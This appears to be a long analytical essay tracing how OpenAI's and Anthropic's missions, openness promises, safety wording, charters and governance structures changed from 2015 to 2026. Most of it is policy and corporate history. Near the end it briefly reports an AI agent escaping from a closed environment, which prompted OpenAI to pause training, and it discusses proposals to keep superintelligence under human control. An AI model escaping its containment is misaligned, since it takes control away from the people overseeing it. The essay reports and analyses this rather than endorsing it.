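Hassabis had his own reasons to dislike OpenAI's message, since his lab was competing with it for researchers. But Sutskever conceded the point on its merits. His email clearly reinterpreted "open" to mean sharing benefits rather than sharing research. This was not entirely new, though, since Altman had been planning exceptions to openness since June.

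OpenAI published a version of this reservation on an early "About" page, from when Musk was still a sponsor. It wrote that in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". OpenAI left out the part about recruitment and added a promise that Sutskever had not made: "We will not keep information private for private benefit".

### From GPT-2 to open weights

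The first big test of OpenAI's promise to be open came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a program that could continue text so well that the result often looked human-written. OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data and training code, because it feared people would use the full system for abuse such as mass-produced disinformation. WIRED's *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public* contrasted this with the founders' plan to make discoveries and "give them away for the common good".

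Researchers objected too. ACM SIGAI, a computing society's interest group on AI, passed on an analysis by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation. The foundation called the move a "unilateral decision" that endangered "the open publication norms that currently prevail" in language research. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, ending with the largest in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 therefore fits what OpenAI had written on its "About" page, because the lab withheld the largest version over a safety concern and shared it nine months later.

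In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, a much larger successor, only through an interface for paying customers. It published a detailed paper about the model but not the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which outsiders would need to run it themselves. OpenAI said this was safer because it could cut off customers who misused the interface but could never recall a published model. It also argued that few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and said that sales would help pay for its research.

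Critics found the commercial reason more convincing than the others, especially after Microsoft received an exclusive licence to the underlying model that September. Musk, who had left the board in 2018, wrote on Twitter that this seemed like the opposite of open. OpenAI could reply that income spent on its mission is not a "private benefit", but that was only partly true because by then it also had capped-profit investors to reward.

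With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI stopped sharing much of the science as well. The model's technical report, about a hundred pages long, covered its test results and risks but left out its size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic responded that the report ended the "open" in OpenAI, and that outsiders could not look for biases in a model without knowing what it was trained on.

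Sutskever defended the decision in an interview with The Verge, saying that competition was at that point a weightier reason than safety and that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. This is strange coming from the author of the January 2016 email, in which he planned for OpenAI to become less open because of danger. The email contains nothing about protecting a lead over competitors. Keeping training methods from rivals is also very hard to reconcile with the promise on the "About" page.

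A year later OpenAI described openness as access. In the post that gave its fundraising totals, it pointed to "broad access to today's most powerful AI, including a free version". This was a slight overstatement, because free ChatGPT users at the time got the older GPT-3.5 and had to pay for GPT-4. Still, a free chatbot probably reached far more people than published code would have, and it is close to what Sutskever had meant by the fruits of AI.

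The pressure to release models returned in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a strong and apparently cheap model. Asked about releasing weights during a question session on Reddit, Altman replied, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here" (Willison, 2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority (Willison, 2025; Fortune, 2025). Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, suggested only that OpenAI would think about open-sourcing more of its older models, which Futurism's *For Altman's Eyes Only* dismissed as "table scraps".

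In August 2025, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone run, modify and sell them. They were its first language models with public weights since GPT-2. The company wanted to widen access and get developers to build on American models instead of Chinese ones. Open-source advocates objected that OpenAI had kept the training data private, so outsiders could use the models but not reproduce them. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched the more capable GPT-5 without releasing its weights.

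OpenAI's position is roughly the same at the end of 2026. It sells access to its strongest models, gives some access away, and keeps their weights private. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI warned that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, but it didn't mention competition as a reason.

### Were readers misled?

OpenAI's answer is that "Elon understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". As evidence, it published Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup", in a 2024 post. The post's main text quoted the email up to "not share the science" but left out the parenthesis about recruitment that followed, which appeared only in the full copy attached to the post. The email is good evidence of what Musk knew, which mattered once he had sued, but the public could not read it until that post, more than eight years after the launch.

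Nobody seems to have asked ordinary readers in 2015 what they thought "open" meant, but the reporters' paraphrases are a reasonable guide. Higginbotham understood that any advances would be public, and Wired's writers understood that OpenAI would give its technology away. Alexander, who read the coverage closely and wrote a long rebuttal, also thought the founders were proposing to open-source very powerful AI. Hassabis, who led a rival lab, got the same impression from the founders' interviews, and if he misunderstood the plan, newspaper readers probably did too.

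The announcement was worded cautiously, and a careful reader could have noticed that OpenAI had promised very little. Altman's interview with Levy is harder to excuse. He said that even superhuman AI would be open source, though three weeks earlier he had proposed that the board control the release of dangerous technology, an exception he considered important enough for the bylaws. He may have been speaking loosely, or have expected the board to refuse consent only rarely, but he still left the exception out.

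The tax application is almost as bad. OpenAI filed it in September 2016 and told the IRS that it would share its software, even though Sutskever, its research director, had told three of his co-founders in an email eight months earlier that sharing the science was optional.

OpenAI's founders misled the public about how far their openness would go and how long it would last, and Sutskever's remark about recruitment shows that at least one of them saw an advantage in appearing more open than they planned to be. It is less likely that they were already hiding a plan to keep secrets for commercial reasons. The emails from 2015 and early 2016 contain no such plan, and Brockman explained the safety exception to Wired. The secrecy around GPT-4 departed from both the founders' private understanding of "open" and the public one.

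## How did OpenAI's official wording change between 2016 and 2026?

OpenAI first dropped openness from the mission on its tax returns. In the return for 2016, it said it was trying to build AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It left both phrases out of the return for 2018, and by the return for 2024 it had replaced the rest of the text.

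Willison extracted the mission descriptions from OpenAI's Form 990 returns for 2016 to 2024. They come in six versions separated by five edits.

| Return for | OpenAI removed | OpenAI added |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | (first version) | A goal to "advance digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", while being "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; a wish to "help the world build safe AI technology", to see the benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", and to share plans openly |
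| 2018 | The "larger community" and the open sharing of "plans and capabilities" | Nothing |
| 2020 | "as a whole"; "We think" | "OpenAI believes" |
| 2021 | "goal is to advance digital intelligence"; "most likely to"; "help the world build" | "mission is to build general-purpose artificial intelligence"; "develop and responsibly deploy"; a belief in AI's potential for "profound, positive impact" |
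| 2022 | "the company's" | "safely", before "benefits humanity"; "our" |
| 2024 | Everything else, including "safely", "safe AI technology", "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" and "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

OpenAI made no changes in the returns for 2017, 2019 and 2023.

The table lists returns by the year they cover, but OpenAI completes them much later. Chris Clark, then its chief operating officer, signed the return for 2018 on 15 November 2019, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a database entry based on the filing. By then, OpenAI had created its capped-profit company, and it released the largest GPT-2 model that month. Altman signed the return for 2024 on 17 November 2025, a few weeks after the restructuring. If OpenAI kept to the same timetable in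 between, it added "safely" in late 2023, about a year after launching ChatGPT.

According to the 2018 return, the controller and the chief operating officer reviewed it with an outside accountant, and the board's finance committee then approved it. A mission statement reviewed this way may get less thought than one the whole company debates.

The nonprofit that filed the returns also shrank. In 2018 it had 113 employees and took in $49.9 million in contributions. For 2024 it reported one employee and $4,433 in contributions, and it spent almost all of its $7.8 million budget on grants. By then the companies it controlled did the research and sold the products, so the nonprofit was describing a mission that those companies mostly carried out.

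No later version has turned up. In January 2026, ProPublica's *Openai Inc* listed the returns for 2016 to 2024, and in July Charity Navigator's *Openai Inc* still showed the one-sentence mission. OpenAI probably signed its 2025 return in November 2026, and these filings can take months to reach public databases.

The 2021 edit went further than either of the earlier ones. OpenAI had previously aimed to help "the world" build safe AI, but now it planned to develop and deploy the technology itself. It also replaced "most likely to benefit humanity" with the more confident "benefits humanity". The new wording suited a lab that had begun selling access to GPT-3 the year before, but it fitted badly with the Charter, under which building AGI is only one way to fulfil the mission. OpenAI told the IRS in three consecutive returns that its mission was to build something very close to AGI, although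 Brockman has said that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI".

### The word "safely"

Ebrahim (2026) noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement in its latest tax return. He wrote that OpenAI "used to say" it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", and he connected the change with OpenAI becoming a business increasingly focused on profits. He thought the change was newsworthy because OpenAI was facing several lawsuits over the safety of its products.

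He was right about the deletion, but the sentence he quoted had appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023. The phrase "safe AI technology" had been in every return since the first.

Gioino (2026) confused the two phrases in the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writing that "safely" had been in every previous filing. The year-by-year texts in the same article show that the word was not there before 2022. The headline also miscounts the changes, because six versions make five edits. The article's more important claim, that OpenAI had removed all safety language from the mission line, is correct.

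The 2024 return is probably not the last in which OpenAI will claim tax-exempt status, although Gioino also described it that way. The for-profit company never had that status, but the nonprofit still does. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation continues to qualify as a public charity. OpenAI could put the word back in any future return.

Adding "safely" did not change the meaning much, because the 2021 version already said that OpenAI would "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology", which seems to cover the same dangers. OpenAI made a bigger change when it later removed all of the safety language at once.

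Ebrahim saw the deletion as a change in priorities, and told readers that the edits "explicitly signal" that OpenAI was putting profits above the safety of its products. The main reason to doubt this is that the new sentence repeats the mission in the 2018 Charter almost word for word, without the Charter's definition of AGI. Jack Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, described its goal in nearly the same words to Congress that April, as ensuring that powerful AI "benefits all of humanity". Before the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI had also put the sentence into its certificate of incorporation, which has far more legal force than a tax return.

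OpenAI therefore had two official missions for years, and only the one on its tax returns mentioned safety. In its 2018 return, OpenAI reported that it had published a Charter with principles for carrying out its mission, but it still described that mission in the old words about "digital intelligence".

OpenAI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* still uses the deleted phrase on the next page, in the section on the year's achievements. A passage explaining why the nonprofit set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 refers to "building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity". This suggests that OpenAI was probably not trying to erase the word "safely".

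OpenAI could have copied the Charter's sentence into any tax return since 2018, but did so only just after the restructuring. Routine legal tidying-up would explain the timing, since the agreement with California's Attorney General gave the nonprofit and the new public benefit corporation the same mission, and it made sense to use that wording on the tax form too. The edit is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had come to care less about safety. Ebrahim's point about accountability is stronger, because the mission that now applies everywhere omits the word "safely". Directors must consider only that mission in safety and security decisions, a rule that Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general obtained.

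OpenAI's own explanation is of limited help. In a statement quoted by Gioino, the company said it had "rephrased" the mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The phrase about safe AGI comes from OpenAI's 2019 announcement of its capped-profit company, so the statement seems to describe a rephrasing from several years before the one on the tax form.

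### Profit and fair shares

The other deletions of 2024 are better evidence of how OpenAI had changed. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI told the IRS that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to the Associated Press. Altman said in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". The deleted phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" fairly described OpenAI at that time.

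OpenAI's description of itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" stopped being accurate in 2019, when it took on investors. A lab that cannot pay for its research without investors has some need to generate a return, even if, as OpenAI could have argued, those investors had agreed to put the mission first and the nonprofit itself owed them nothing. OpenAI kept the phrase in its tax filings for five more years, and removing it made the text more accurate.

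OpenAI also dropped the aim of ensuring that AI's benefits are "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". "All of humanity" covers "widely" but not "evenly". If AGI made a few thousand shareholders enormously rich and everyone else slightly better off, that would satisfy the new mission but not the old one. The headlines were about safety, and this omission got much less attention.

In October 2024, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press that the organisation's mission had remained constant. The sentence in the Charter had not changed, but by then OpenAI had changed the mission stated in its tax returns at least three times.

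### Did OpenAI talk less about safety?

OpenAI's public writing changed in the opposite direction from its tax return. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's website, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. It counted how often 75 concepts appeared each year, treating "safe", "safety" and "safely" as one concept.

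| Year | "Safe" | "Risk" | "Ethics" | "Benefit humanity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2016 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 30 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 24 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 1 | 18 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 7 | 18 |
| 2025 (to July) | 322 | 199 | 3 | 10 |

Mentions of safety rose more than tenfold between 2022 and 2024. Mission language was always much rarer, with no more than 18 mentions a year.

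Only 16 of the 424 articles contained the word "ethics" or a variant of it, and most of those used it once. It appeared most often in the announcement of a new chief compliance officer, Scott Schools, where it was part of his previous job title at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them contained "ethics" in the text. The word was more common in OpenAI's research publications, appearing in 31 of the 180 reviewed.

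The researchers counted raw totals without dividing them by the amount of text, which may make the rise look steeper than it was. OpenAI became a much bigger company after ChatGPT, and if it published more and longer articles, almost every word would have become more frequent. As a rough check, mentions of "alignment", the technical term for getting AI systems to do what people intend, fell from 57 in 2022 to 40 in 2024 in the same data. If OpenAI had simply been writing more about everything, that number should have gone up too.

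Words can also change their meaning. "Policy" had 143 mentions in 2017, more than in any later year, though OpenAI had little to do with governments then. Most of those mentions probably used the word as it is used in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, where a policy is the rule by which a program chooses its actions. The meaning of "safe" may have shifted too, since it can refer to preventing a catastrophe or to keeping a chatbot from swearing.

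The study also has smaller problems. Its yearly figures for "ethics" add up to 16, the number of articles containing the term, even though five of those articles used it more than once. The figures may therefore count articles instead of uses, or leave out variants such as "ethical". The researchers also collected the articles as they stood on the website in 2025. They found no mention of safety in 2015, which fits the founding announcement now on OpenAI's site, but the copy that the Future of Life Institute published on launch day included the word "safely".

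Despite these problems, the study makes it hard to argue that OpenAI had lost interest in talking about safety by the time it edited its tax return. It cannot show whether OpenAI talked about safety less afterwards, because the data end four months before Altman signed the return. Word counts also can't show how much OpenAI spent on safety or whether it ever delayed a product for safety reasons, since they treat a promise to test a model the same as an apology for not testing it.

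Wilfley and colleagues link their results to "ethics-washing", in which a company uses ethical language to improve its reputation without accepting limits on what it does. They argue that a leading developer's vocabulary influences which risks and whose expertise count. "Safety" and "risk" suggest problems that engineers can measure and reduce, whereas "ethics" raises questions about whether to build something at all. A company could plausibly prefer "safety" and "risk" for this reason, but the counts would look the same if OpenAI's staff were mostly engineers writing about their work.

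### The Charter and "Our principles"

Some reporters in 2018 read OpenAI's Charter as little more than a statement about AGI. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported that OpenAI's mission "going forward" would be to develop the kind of systems that the Charter defined as AGI. But OpenAI had said its mission was to make sure that such systems benefit everyone, whoever built them.

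Eight years after the Charter, Altman published a second list of principles on 26 April 2026, the day before Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the mission sentence and then sets out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The Charter had four headings, on broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation.

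The Charter mentions AGI 12 times, and Altman's new post mentions it twice. *Their principles*, a critical Substack commentary by caput, cites these counts and concludes that OpenAI has downgraded AGI to a footnote. That overstates the change, since one of the two remaining mentions is in the mission sentence. The missing definition matters more. The Charter specified what sort of system OpenAI meant, so people could argue about whether one existed. Altman writes about "truly general AI" and "superintelligence" without defining either.

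Both texts oppose the concentration of power. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to "minimize conflicts of interest" among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise this goal. It also said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. Altman doesn't repeat the duty or the promise about conflicts. He wants as many people as possible to have access to AI, and wants key decisions about it to be "made via democratic processes", not just by AI labs.

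That last principle goes beyond the Charter, in which OpenAI promised to make decisions for humanity. Altman now wrote that humanity should take part in making them, but he didn't explain how. The principle of universal prosperity is much more concrete, because Altman used it to justify what OpenAI was already doing, such as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" and building datacentres all over the world. In the Charter, broad benefit was mainly a limit on how OpenAI could use its power, but in the new post it is also a reason for OpenAI to grow.

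The approach to safety also changed. The Charter committed OpenAI to "doing the research required to make AGI safe" and to getting other developers to adopt that research. Altman's main concern is whether society can cope with AI once people are using it. Under "resilience", he writes that no lab can ensure a good future alone. He gives the example of models that make it easier to create a new pathogen, and says society would need defences that work on any pathogen. He also wants OpenAI's models to help secure important software against attack.

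Altman calls this an expansion of "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing increasingly capable systems so that people can adjust to each one. He traces the practice to GPT-2. He now writes that OpenAI's worry about releasing that model was "misplaced" but led it to discover the strategy. In one sentence, he adds that OpenAI must "make safe systems" and continue its technical work on alignment, which had been the first commitment in the Charter's section on safety.

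This view of safety is defensible, because making one company's model behave well isn't enough to protect a hospital from hackers who can use another company's. But the new emphasis also makes it easier to justify releasing a model, since each release becomes part of how society learns. Altman does promise to err "on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty", and to relax restrictions as evidence accumulates.

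### The promise to assist a rival

The Charter's most unusual commitment was that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

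A year later, when it announced its capped-profit company, OpenAI said it was "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if investors got less or nothing. This wording was more specific about what investors could lose, but slightly weaker, since being willing to merge is a smaller commitment than promising to stop competing.

Altman left the promise out of the new principles. In the nearest equivalent, he expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments, international bodies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems of alignment, safety or society "before proceeding further with our work".

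The Charter's promise applies when another developer is ahead, and it would require OpenAI to give up its own attempt. Altman's sentence could apply when OpenAI is ahead, and he seems to accept that it might then have to wait, which the Charter never quite required of a leading lab. But OpenAI would resume its own work afterwards, with no obligation to help a competitor reach AGI first. Altman also describes only what he expects, whereas the Charter made a commitment, and he doesn't specify what would cause OpenAI to wait.

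The old promise was weaker than it looked, because OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, whether it was careful enough and how close it was to AGI. A company can nearly always find something wrong with a competitor's values. Still, if a careful lab seemed likely to build AGI within two years, outsiders could point to the Charter and ask OpenAI why it was still competing. It's much harder to say when OpenAI would have failed to live up to Altman's sentence.

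Some coverage overstated the change. A report carried by Index.vn called the new text "a 180-degree shift" on collaboration and competition. The report correctly noted that Altman no longer mentions stepping aside. It also claimed that the text implied OpenAI would put competitiveness ahead of "AI for everyone" if necessary, and quoted Altman's remark that OpenAI is "a much larger force in the world" than it was. But Altman makes that remark while promising to be open about changes to the principles. The only trade-off he describes is giving up some user empowerment for more resilience, which would mean more caution.

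The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, two months after Altman's post, with no notice that OpenAI had withdrawn it. OpenAI describes it there as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". Altman introduces his own list as "the principles that guide our work" and never mentions the Charter. OpenAI's agreement with California still requires it to publish the Charter, so Altman couldn't have replaced it with a blog post alone. The promise to assist a rival therefore still stands, with the same weak legal force as before.

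OpenAI now has two sets of principles, one in its Charter and one in Altman's post, and they conflict on what it would do if a safer lab got ahead. Altman promised in the post to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not say whether the Charter's commitment still applied.

### Limits on superintelligence

By June 2026, OpenAI had also published a page that stated the mission along with the condition that powerful systems "must remain safe, aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". In the autumn, Altman made control his main theme. In early November, he wrote on X that people must never cede control to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and that OpenAI opposed a future in which people only do the tasks that AI systems choose to reward.

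In *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, O'Shei (2026) called Altman's position incoherent. He argued that AI already determines what gets rewarded in many industries, because developers who refuse to use coding tools fall behind colleagues who use them. He also pointed out that OpenAI encourages people to use its products as much as possible. This is a good objection to the idea that loss of control lies entirely in the future. But it doesn't make Altman's position incoherent, because he was worried about systems that people could no longer stop, and a society can still regulate or ban a technology that puts pressure on workers.

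On 30 November 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT, Altman and Brockman turned the theme into a proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They begin with a "core belief" that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in control. They give this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

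They proposed two principles for all leading labs. The first would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, though the limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second would require a lab to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) reported their argument that alignment alone might not be enough, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

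This argument departs from the 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI assumed that its task was to make AGI safe and share its benefits, and set no limit on how capable the technology should become. Altman and Brockman now wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. They left the mission sentence unchanged, but on this reading a system could do exactly what its developers intended and still be too capable to build.

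The proposal also handles competition differently from the Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that got close to building AGI and to assist it instead. In November, OpenAI wanted every lab to accept the same limits so that cautious labs would not fall behind. Shared limits could slow the whole industry, which assisting one project could not. But they require competitors to agree, while OpenAI could have kept its Charter promise on its own.

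OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had proposed this the week before and published OpenAI's own scores. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Labs could use it to compare their models, but it doesn't directly show how a model compares with people, which is what the limits are supposed to address. OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

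Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. As an example of restraint, they said that in September OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed environment.

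Landymore (2026) was less polite in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, comparing the announcement to a headline in the satirical newspaper The Onion and wishing that there were "someone who could do something about it". OpenAI also compared poorly with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced hours earlier that his company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore's joke is a little unfair, since Altman had done something about it, and the article itself mentions OpenAI's September pause.

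In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment on the post, Downes (2026) called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the second principle. A lab that had to prove its safeguards before going further would face a serious limit as long as someone else judged the proof, but OpenAI did not propose a judge.

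## What does "safety" mean in Anthropic's mission, and how has it been read?

Anthropic introduced itself on 28 May 2021 as "an AI safety and research company" that had raised $124 million. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela Amodei, had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. In this announcement, "safety" was a research topic. The company wanted to make large models more reliable and easier to interpret, and to build human feedback into their development (Anthropic, 2021). The announcement did not mention catastrophes or competition between labs.

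Anthropic did write about building AI. The headline was about "more reliable, general AI systems", and Dario Amodei said the company's research would help it build "more capable" systems and "then deploy" them for people's benefit. He expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". A careful reader could tell that Anthropic planned to build powerful AI and eventually release it, but not that the company would sell that AI or that its models would compete with the best in the world.

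Reporters saw Anthropic mostly as a breakaway from OpenAI. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* contrasted OpenAI, a "research and deployment" company, with Anthropic, which billed itself as "safety and research". This made Anthropic look like the lab that wouldn't deploy its models, although Amodei had just said it would. Tech Brew also noted that Anthropic's funding was 6.5 times the average for a first large round, and that nobody outside the company knew much about how it would reach its goals.

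In 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The company, which had around 40 employees, said the money would pay for "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study the safety of models that need a lot of computing power. Amodei now spoke of "usable, integrated AI systems that benefit society", which sounds more like a product. Anthropic did not explain in either post how investors would get their $704 million back.

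"Safety" took on a much larger meaning in March 2023, when *Core views on AI safety* explained that Anthropic existed because AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and "we aren't confident it will go well". Anthropic became known as the worried lab, though it released its chatbot, Claude, the week after publishing the essay. Amodei has since put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

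Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, found the essay unpersuasive because it didn't discuss anyone's incentives. The founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", he wrote, and a company that expected to resist them needed to explain how. Later that year, Anthropic gave part of an answer in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which clearly presented safety as a reason to compete. Anthropic wrote that effective safety research "depends on building frontier models", meaning the most capable ones, and that commercial success would help pay for them.

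Some people say they heard something different in private. Ruben Bloom, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company "commits to not push the frontier". The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* discusses a similar claim, that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. None of the public texts from 2021 to 2023 described above contains such a promise. Oliver Habryka, another critic who helps run LessWrong, admits that the evidence is "largely private". Several people remember the same assurance, so Anthropic's staff probably gave it, but outsiders can't establish who authorised it or how firm it was.

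### A legal purpose without the word "safety"

Anthropic's legal purpose has always begun with building AI. The rewording Willison noted, which came after the first certificate of 2021, changed only the end of the clause, so that it referred to humanity's long-term benefit. The company still committed "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI", and it used almost the same wording in its October 2026 prospectus.

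The clause doesn't mention safety, so any commitment to it has to come from the word "responsibly". Anthropic also has to develop advanced AI itself to fulfil its purpose, whereas OpenAI could fulfil its mission by helping another lab. A long delay would be compatible with the clause, but giving up AI development permanently would be hard to reconcile with it.

The change to "long-term benefit" probably made little practical difference. The new wording makes it easier to justify giving up revenue now to avoid a disaster later, but also to justify moving fast if the company believes a less careful lab would otherwise develop the technology first. Anthropic has since used both arguments.

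### Who can interpret the mission?

Anthropic's board decides what the company's purpose requires, so whoever chooses the board has most of the power to interpret the mission. Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to take the choice of directors away from investors. The 2021 investment documents already included an early version, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the LTBT is a "purpose trust", whose trustees serve a goal instead of named beneficiaries. That goal is the same as Anthropic's own, so trustees and directors have to interpret the same vague mission statement. The trustees' role was to deal with extreme events and to make sure that leaders tested future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market above everything else. Anthropic did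 not expect them to interfere in its "ordinary commercial strategy".

The trustees gained control of the board slowly. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the company's certificate from Delaware and described its terms in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The trustees would get the right to choose three of five directors in May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had reportedly raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, but according to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, directors appointed by the trustees became a majority only on 14 April 2026. That was still within the four years that Anthropic had allowed in 2023.

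The prospectus describes a second centre of power, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. Anthropic will issue this company a special share just before the sale of shares to the public is complete. Votes will then be divided as follows.

| Class of stock | Who holds it | What its holders can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and existing shareholders, including the founders | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote |
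| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| F (one share) | The founders' company | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the directors whom the LTBT doesn't choose |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| T (one share) | The LTBT | The election and removal of a majority of directors |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained that the founders will keep their 50.1% even if they give away nearly all their other shares. Each has pledged to give away 80%. If most of them can't agree how to vote, their share will follow the split among the Class A votes. Their control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the company for 90 days, while the LTBT's share does not expire.

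In a serious dispute over the mission, the trustees could replace most of the directors, who could then replace the chief executive. The founders could not stop that through an ordinary election, but they might be able to change the rules. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that large enough majorities of stockholders could alter the LTBT's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded from the new terms that the founders can overrule the LTBT if the employees vote with them. If he is right, the trustees' power depends on disagreement between founders and staff, or at least on the founders' reluctance to start a public fight.

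The trustees' backgrounds have changed too. The first five included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, who has since left. In October 2026 the four serving trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist. None is mainly known for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks they look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

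A stronger trust might not be safer. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School warn of a "Ben & Jerry's risk", named after the ice cream company. In Fortune's (2026) summary of their paper, this is the danger that people appointed to guard a mission will harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended. At an AI lab, for example, trustees might remove leaders they considered reckless, only for the staff to leave for a less careful competitor. This risk is a reason to choose trustees carefully rather than to let the founders judge their own conduct.

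### The promise to pause

Anthropic gave "responsibly" a much more precise meaning in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy set out safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), that had to be in place before models reached certain dangerous capabilities. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

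Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in an essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*. When a critic complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear when it would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy.

The promise always had an exception. In the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic weakened the promise considerably in the second version, in October 2024, 16 months before the headlines about it. Under that version, it might loosen its restrictions if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

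Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one lab stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful labs would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

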